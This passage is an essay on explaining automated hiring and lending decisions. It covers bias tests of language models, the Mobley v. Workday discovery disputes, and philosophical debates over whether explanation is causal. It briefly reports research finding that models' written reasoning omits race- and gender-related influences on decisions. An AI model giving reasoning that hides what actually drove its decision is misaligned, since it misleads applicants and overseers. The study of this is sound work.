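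Reading activations without editing them provides weaker evidence. If a researcher can detect an applicant's race in the activations, the information is present in the model but may not affect the decision. In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks estimated which internal features pushed the answer towards "yes" or "no". They found features related to race and gender even where the written reasoning mentioned neither. They drew no firm conclusion because they had few models and many ways to analyse them. Both methods also need access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

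### Instructions, later training and training text

With a language model, part of the answer to the statistical question is in the prompt. An instruction to interview only the top 10% acts as a threshold, though no one can say what score it corresponds to. Anyone with access to the model can test an instruction by changing it and running the same CV again, which takes far less work than retraining. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, the gap reached 15 points for some combinations of model, company description and anti-discrimination wording. Keita and colleagues found that asking for a senior expert instead of an ordinary recruiter widened the pay gap in some models and narrowed it in others.

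Later training is harder to test from outside. Gao and colleagues think it explains why models stopped favouring White names after 2023. That is plausible, but they had only one model from 2023, and newer models also differ from it in size and training text. Arcuschin and colleagues made a better comparison, between QwQ-32B, which had extra training in reasoning, and a closely related model that had only learned to follow instructions. On loan applications, the two had the same number of uncited influences. In this pair, the extra training changed which influences appeared but did not make the reasoning more complete.

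For the data-set question, finding similar training text is different from estimating its effect on the decision. If Nora's rejection includes the phrase "lacks progression", a search might find that phrase in thousands of careers articles, provided that the developer has published the training text or runs the search itself. That would show where the wording could have come from, but the model might have made the same decision if it had been trained without those articles. The text that did affect the decision, perhaps news reports about discrimination, might share no phrases with her rejection.

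Estimating the effect requires attribution methods like those for the essay grader. Even the 3.8 million training examples that Li and colleagues ranked are a small part of the trillions of words that large models usually learn from, so such a ranking leaves out most of the text that could have mattered. The tests of MAGIC used much smaller models. If the developer of a commercial model keeps the training text secret, an applicant can get neither a search of that text nor an estimate of its effect.

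### What the Workday case has brought to light

Answering the correlational question requires records of many real applicants, their groups and their results. Tests with altered CVs can't replace these records, because groups may get different results even if names have no effect. In the United States, the main attempt to get such records is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruiting software and was turned down every time. He and others accuse the company of discrimination by race, age and disability. The tools at issue compare applications with job descriptions or suggest past applicants to recruiters. They may not be general language models, but applicants find it just as hard to learn what the tools did.

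Applicants in the case can claim disparate impact, meaning that a practice harms one group more than another, whatever the motive. According to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the judge refused in July 2026 to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that allows such claims based on age. Group differences are therefore central to the case, but the plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data to measure them.

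| What the plaintiffs need | What has happened |
|---|---|
| The employers that used the AI features | Workday had to supply a list |
| Whether the tools recommended each person | The plaintiffs must find out from the employers |
| The groups of the people in Workday's evaluation data | Workday said it had no such data |
| The results of Workday's bias tests | Workday may keep them confidential |
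| Employers' records of applicants | Workday doesn't have to produce them |
| Workday's reports on its own workforce | Workday must produce them |

The list of employers matters because a person can join the age claim only if the AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened her application. Livermore Vine's *Judge orders Workday to provide list of clients using AI features* (2025) reports that Workday could leave out customers only if it could "determine definitively" that they had received no scores or rankings. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (2025) requires an outside administrator to check each person's employers against the list. The plaintiffs must later show that the software did not recommend them, so, like the people in the SCHUFA cases, they have to establish what happened before anyone has to explain it.

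In a May 2025 discovery order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, the same court accepted Workday's statement that it had no group data for the records it had used to evaluate bias. A year later, the court ruled on the bias tests themselves. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that lawyer-client privilege covered the test data because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The workforce reports were relevant because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, but a report on who works there gives little information about why any applicant failed.

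CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) points out that the plaintiffs could not get employers' applicant records from Workday because, under its contracts, the customers own them. The plaintiffs can still demand the records from the employers. In January 2026, three months after the plaintiffs' lawyers received a customer list, the judge criticised them for not having done so.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the company's filings of 10 November. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and Workday argues that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI features scored them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert had no data on age and gave no opinion on causation. Workday points out that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly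 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference. Most job applications fail, so people who apply widely will be rejected by employers in both groups. Only a comparison of rejection rates could show an effect.

The judge will hear the arguments on 9 March 2027. A test like Karvonen and Marks's would address causation more directly. It could use invented applicants, so no employer would have to hand over anyone's records. But it would require access to the tools with the employers' settings, which none of these orders gives the plaintiffs.

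## Whether these are several questions or one causal question

Most of the tests in the cases above involve changing something, such as a name on a CV, an essay in the training set or the target of a health care model, and checking whether the decision changes. Nora's five questions might therefore be one causal question asked about different parts of a system. Kasirzadeh argues against this in the 2019 paper, on the grounds that facts about statistics, optimisation and mathematical structure help to explain a decision without being among its causes.

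### Explaining without causes

The paper's simplest example is a mother who can't share 23 strawberries equally among three children. She fails because 3 does not divide 23, no matter how patient she is or in what order she hands them out. The philosopher Marc Lange, whose book *Because Without Cause* Kasirzadeh cites, holds that arithmetic makes her failure more inevitable than any cause could, since she would fail even if the laws of physics were different.

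The bridges of Königsberg are another standard example. Seven bridges joined the four parts of the city, and nobody could find a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. In the 1730s Leonhard Euler proved that no such walk existed. A walker who passes through a part of the city uses two of its bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. So only the parts where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four parts did.

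Biology has similar explanations, such as the one for why many species produce about as many males as females. Suppose a population has 100 males and 200 females, which together have 600 young. Each of the young has one father and one mother, so males have six on average and females have three. If sons and daughters take equal resources to raise, parents who produce more sons then get more grandchildren, and the share of males rises until the numbers are equal. The explanation leaves out the population's actual history, because every starting point leads to the same ratio. Kasirzadeh cites two philosophers on such optimality models. Collin Rice thinks they can explain without giving causes, and Angela Potochnik defends them for their generality. A critic could reply that natural selection is itself a cause.

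Kasirzadeh applies the idea to software. If a hospital uses linear programming to plan its nurses' shifts, the mathematics of optimisation is part of the reason for the schedule. The simplex method, for example, moves from one possible schedule to a better one until it can't improve any further. Machine learning also optimises, so an explanation of Nora's rejection should mention the mathematics of optimisation too.

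Explaining a decision by optimality works well for Kasirzadeh's own model, because the squared error for people with short previous jobs has a single minimum, at 2.8 years, and training ends there wherever it starts. But her paper is about deep neural networks, whose loss usually has many low points. In the medical imaging tests by Lockfisch and colleagues, networks that differed only in some random starting weights gave different diagnoses for the same image. Optimality can't explain why a network rejected an applicant if an equally good network would have accepted them.

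The choice of method often explains even less. If only one schedule is best, every correct method finds it, so the costs and constraints explain why a nurse works on Sunday, whichever method the hospital used. The method matters only if several schedules tie for best. Kasirzadeh also points out that the equations of back propagation, the usual way to calculate how each weight affects the loss, follow from the chain rule of calculus. This helps explain why training works, but any other correct way of calculating those effects would have led to the same prediction for Nora.

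### A trained model as a mathematical object

In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman goes further and argues that, strictly speaking, a model contains no causes. A trained model is a function that pairs each input with an output. The computer that runs it is a physical object. If its chip overheats and it displays the wrong score, the computer has malfunctioned, but the function hasn't changed. On this view, Nora's row doesn't cause the 2.8, just as 7 and 5 don't cause their sum to be 12.

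Buijsman still accepts most of the usual methods of explanation, because the output depends on the input, and the function depends on the training data and the optimisation procedure. For example, some face recognition systems were much less accurate for people with dark skin. Researchers traced this to training sets of mainly light-skinned faces, and more representative data reduced the gap. For Buijsman, the training data explains the gap because the gap depended on it, and we don't have to call the data a cause.

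Dependence in mathematics can run both ways. Software for counterfactual explanations starts from a desired output and finds the nearest input that produces it, so we could equally say that the input depends on the output. Yet nobody would explain Nora's short job by her rejection. Buijsman answers that software has a built-in order, since every computer that runs the model must have her row before it can calculate her score. But this order comes from causal steps in the computer, so Buijsman's account needs causes to get the direction right.

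Nora is also asking about an event, her rejection by a particular computer on a particular day, and events have causes. Buijsman's view is better suited to questions about the function itself, such as whether it could ever accept someone with a short previous job. That view also doesn't help Kasirzadeh separate the five questions, because it makes the question about Nora's features as non-causal as the questions about training.

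### The case that every explanation is causal

Tim Miller's survey of research on explanation, which Kasirzadeh quotes, treats explanations as causal and leaves non-causal ones out of scope, without settling whether they exist. Buijsman mentions David Watson and Luciano Floridi among the philosophers who have applied a causal account of explanation to machine learning.

Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, build causation into the meaning of "because". Suppose a thatched house burns down during a drought. Bob, a neighbor whose roof is also thatched, wonders whether to replace it. He considers four possibilities equally likely: only the thatch matters, only the drought matters, the fire needed both, or either was enough. "Because the roof was thatched" rules out the possibility that only the drought matters, so Bob has more reason to replace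 his roof. Harding et al. measure how good an explanation is by how much it improves the listener's choices.

They acknowledge that they assume "why?" asks for causal information, and elsewhere they speak more cautiously of "typically causal" dependence. Their account therefore can't establish that assumption, but it does show that one rejection can have several good causal explanations. Nora may be deciding whether to stay in her job for two more months, while a regulator may be deciding whether to make the company change its target variable, so the two need to know about different causes.

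In *Position*, whose full title calls explainable AI "causality in disguise", Amir-Hossein Karimi tries to prove that explanation requires a causal model. The paper sorts the field's questions into six:

1. What explains the distribution of the data?
2. Which underlying factors generate the data?
3. How does the model turn inputs into outputs?
4. How do the model's internal mechanisms work?
5. Why did the model make this decision for this input?
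6. Why would the decision have been different for another input?

Karimi states two theorems about the true structural causal model, the full set of equations for how each variable depends on its causes. The sufficiency theorem is that anyone with this model can answer all six questions accurately and completely. Under the necessity theorem, a model with even one wrong equation or the wrong distribution of background factors will give at least one wrong answer.

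### Whether the theorems settle it

The proofs depend on a definition and an assumption. If M is the true causal model, M̂ is any other model under consideration and Q is one of the six questions, we can write them as

$$\text{correct answer to }Q=Q(\mathcal M)$$

$$\hat{\mathcal M}\neq\mathcal M\;\Rightarrow\;Q(\hat{\mathcal M})\neq Q(\mathcal M)\ \text{ for at least one }Q$$

The definition counts an answer as correct if it matches what the true model predicts, so someone with the true model can answer correctly. The assumption is that two different models always disagree on at least one of the questions. Together, the definition and this assumption immediately imply that every other model gets at least one answer wrong, which is the necessity theorem. The theorems therefore can't show that explanations have to be causal, because the definition already requires it.

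Karimi denies that this is a tautology and compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best possible predictor for a given problem. Researchers almost never have this predictor, but it is what they are trying to approximate. The comparison is a reasonable defence of setting an ideal. But people who compare predictors already agree that fewer errors are better, whereas Kasirzadeh and Karimi disagree about whether every explanation should aim at a causal model.

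The ideal also requires far more than Nora needs. To find out whether two more months in her last job would have been enough, the company only has to run its trained model again. It doesn't need to know whether an illness or a career gap shortened that job. The necessity theorem applies only to someone who wants complete answers to all six questions.

Yet the six questions don't cover everything she might ask. The first two are about how the world produces data, and the other four take the trained model as given. None is about how the training records or the loss function led to that model. The five former employees with long previous jobs stayed 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6 years, so their mean and median are both 5. Suppose two companies have only these records, and the first trains with squared error while the second trains with absolute error. Their data and trained models are identical, so they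 get the same answers to all six questions. But if both remove the employee who stayed 6 years and retrain, the first predicts 4.75 years and the second still predicts 5.

This creates a dilemma for Karimi. If the causal model includes the training process, the two companies have different causal models that can't be distinguished using the six questions, so the assumption is false. If the causal model leaves out training, it can't be used to answer the statistical or data-set question. Karimi could avoid this by adding a seventh question about how different training would have changed the trained model. That would fit the view that explanation is causal, but Karimi would also be conceding that the six questions left out something important on Kasirzadeh's list.

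The representation question causes a different problem, because a causal model starts from a list of variables, and someone has to answer part of the question to choose them. Karimi accepts that there is no single correct way to divide a situation into variables, and that the choice should suit the people who receive the explanation.

### What an experimenter can change

There is a middle position between Kasirzadeh's and Karimi's. In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward held, roughly, that X causes Y if an intervention on X would change Y. An intervention must set the value of X, override whatever normally determines it, affect Y only through X, and be independent of Y's other causes. Random assignment in a drug trial is an intervention of this kind because it determines who takes the drug, regardless of what their doctors would have chosen.

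An analyst at company X can do the same to the loss function by switching from squared to absolute error. The switch affects Nora only through training, and it is independent of the other causes as long as the analyst keeps the same records, columns and random seed. We have already seen that the company then hires her. By Woodward's test, the choice of loss function was a cause of her rejection. The same test works for a training record or the definition of a column. We can summarise the whole system as

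$$\hat f=T(D,L,C),\qquad \text{hire if }\hat f(x)\geq t$$

Here T is the training procedure, D the records, L the target variable and loss function, C the choice of columns, x Nora's row, and t the threshold. We answer the causal question by changing x, the data-set question by changing D, the statistical question by changing L or t, and the representation question by changing C, which usually changes x as well.

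Buijsman agrees that such changes meet Woodward's conditions once we remove the word "cause" from those conditions. Kasirzadeh's own argument also fits the test. In the 2019 paper, Kasirzadeh defends the importance of representation by saying that with a very different representation "we might get a different decision outcome".

Four of the five questions are therefore causal, but they are different. The two companies that trained on the same five records had identical models. Someone who knew everything about such a model could calculate the result for every possible applicant without knowing which loss function the company had used or which records had mattered. The questions also involve different contrasts. Nora can ask why the model rejected her rather than Aron, or why the company used this model rather than one that would have accepted her.

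The correlational question is the exception, because we can find out how often career gaps and rejections occur together without changing anything. On Woodward's account, this makes it the clearest non-causal question of the five, although Kasirzadeh looked for non-causal explanations in mathematics and statistics. For the same reason, its answer alone does not explain Nora's rejection.

### What mathematics explains

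Part of the non-causal claim survives, because the company can change its loss function but not the mathematics. To find the prediction m that minimises squared error, we set the slope of the total error to zero:

$$\frac{d}{dm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-m)^2=-2\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-m)=0\quad\Rightarrow\quad m=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

The fact that minimizing squared error yields the mean explains why choosing squared error had the effect it did. This fact is not a cause in Woodward's sense, because nobody can intervene to make squared error yield the median instead.

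According to Buijsman, several philosophers, including Woodward, have suggested extending the account to any kind of dependence. We would then have to ask what would have happened if squared error had not yielded the mean. Sam Baron and colleagues try to make sense of such questions with impossible worlds, in which mathematical truths are false. Their approach may be useful for a theory of explanation in mathematics, but Nora could not use the answers to such questions.

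The mathematical fact is also the same for every applicant, including those the company hired, so it can't explain why the company rejected Nora rather than Aron unless we add facts about their rows. Mathematics explains more when someone asks why something never happens. A score that flags some people rightly and others wrongly can't have the same positive predictive value, false negative rate and false positive rate for two groups that reoffend at different rates. This follows from the formula for COMPAS's error rates. If a defendant asks why the vendor didn't equalise all three, algebra is enough to explain it, because no change to the weights or training records would have made it possible.

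Buijsman discusses a related theorem as an example of what Lange calls explanation by constraint. Suppose more women than men carry a disease. Unless a test predicts perfectly, at least one of three things must be true on average: its risk estimates are too high or too low for at least one sex, healthy people of one sex get higher estimates than healthy people of the other, or carriers of one sex get higher estimates than carriers of the other.

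Kasirzadeh is therefore right that some why-questions about algorithms have non-causal answers, but these answers mostly concern what any algorithm could do. Nora's statistical question is largely about the choices company X made, which were causes.

### Whether causes are reasons

Even if Nora learned all the causes of her rejection, she could still ask what reason there was for turning her down, as she might ask a human recruiter. Graff (2025), in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, argues that explainable AI methods can't tell her. On one family of views, people's reasons are states that lead them to act, but Graff finds it unclear how anything in a black-box model could amount to treating a fact as counting in favour of a decision. On another, giving someone's reasons means showing why the decision looked good from their point of view, but a model has no recognisable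 beliefs or concerns that could make the decision look good. Graff concludes that we should treat these methods' results as other kinds of explanation, such as causal ones. Calling them reasons could lead people to expect too much of the model and rely on it too heavily.

Graff responds to two defences of reason explanations. Zerilli holds that an explanation in the everyday language of beliefs and aims is often enough to judge whether a decision is justified, if it tracks how the system behaves. *From responsibility to reason-giving explainable artificial intelligence* argues that a person who is responsible for a decision made with AI needs an explanation of its recommendation, and that reason explanations are especially suitable. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, also think it can be appropriate to speak of a system's reasons, and argue from the fact that we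 use these systems because they work so well. But the pneumonia models worked well on the hospital's records too. A doctor who heard that a model's reason for a low score was the patient's asthma might have mistaken a pattern in the records for a medical judgement.

People who give a reason for a decision often try to act consistently with it afterwards. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* therefore rejects the reply, sometimes made, that human decisions are just as opaque as algorithmic ones. A recruiter who told Todd Baker that his CV had an outdated format would be under some pressure to treat the next such CV in the same way. The language model cited the format when it rejected Todd, but it accepted the same CV under the name Tamika Williams.

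### What someone who wants a justification can ask for

*Explanation and the Right to Explanation* (Taylor 2023) describes a lender that refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long loan history. The lender might use this factor because it shows how responsibly people handle credit, or only because it correlates with wealth. To judge whether the refusal was fair, the applicant needs to know which reason the lender had. Taylor doubts that anyone can get such reasons from an automated system, and recommends judging these systems by their outcomes instead. But Taylor accepts that it is unclear how well this would serve all the purposes of an explanation.

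People at the lender decided to predict defaults and to use loan history as a feature, and they can give their reasons. Taylor grants that a system may have reasons "by proxy" in this way, but points out that companies usually keep them secret. A court or regulator can act against secrecy, but it can do less about the exact weight the model gives to loan history, because that weight came from training and perhaps nobody at the lender had a reason for it.

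Outcomes are also more useful for judging a system than for judging a single decision. An audit can show that a lender refuses too many reliable borrowers from one district. But since company X didn't hire Nora, nobody will ever know how long she would have stayed.

In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) distinguish motivating reasons, which moved someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action whether or not anyone had them in mind. They argue that a good explanation has to give motivating reasons, which the usual methods can't do, while a justification needs only normative ones. They compare this with American appeal courts, which check whether a trial judge made legal errors and gave sound reasons, without trying to discover the judge's true motives. In their view, we can trust a reliable and justifiable model even if we can't explain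 it.

One of their own examples suggests that explanations matter more than this. They imagine a simple algorithm that allocates donated organs fairly, except that it cuts a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. People who understood the algorithm would trust it less, so understanding is not sufficient for trust. But their distrust would be justified, and they could find the flaw because they understood the algorithm. If it were opaque, the overall allocation might look fair, and someone would have to test the effect of changing a patient's car to discover the rule.

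A good reason for a decision may also have nothing to do with how the model reached it. Suppose the job legally requires a licence that Nora doesn't have, and the model has no data on licences. The company then has a good reason to reject her, but the model rejected her because her last job was short. It would accept an unlicensed applicant whose last job was long. If the company mentions only the licence, its justification is sound, but it hides a fault in the model that will affect other people.

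Changing Nora's row and retraining the model can show that a 22-month job led to her rejection because the company was predicting length of stay. If she has every qualification the position requires, the company still has to argue that this is a fair reason to reject her, and she can dispute that argument without disputing any of the causes.
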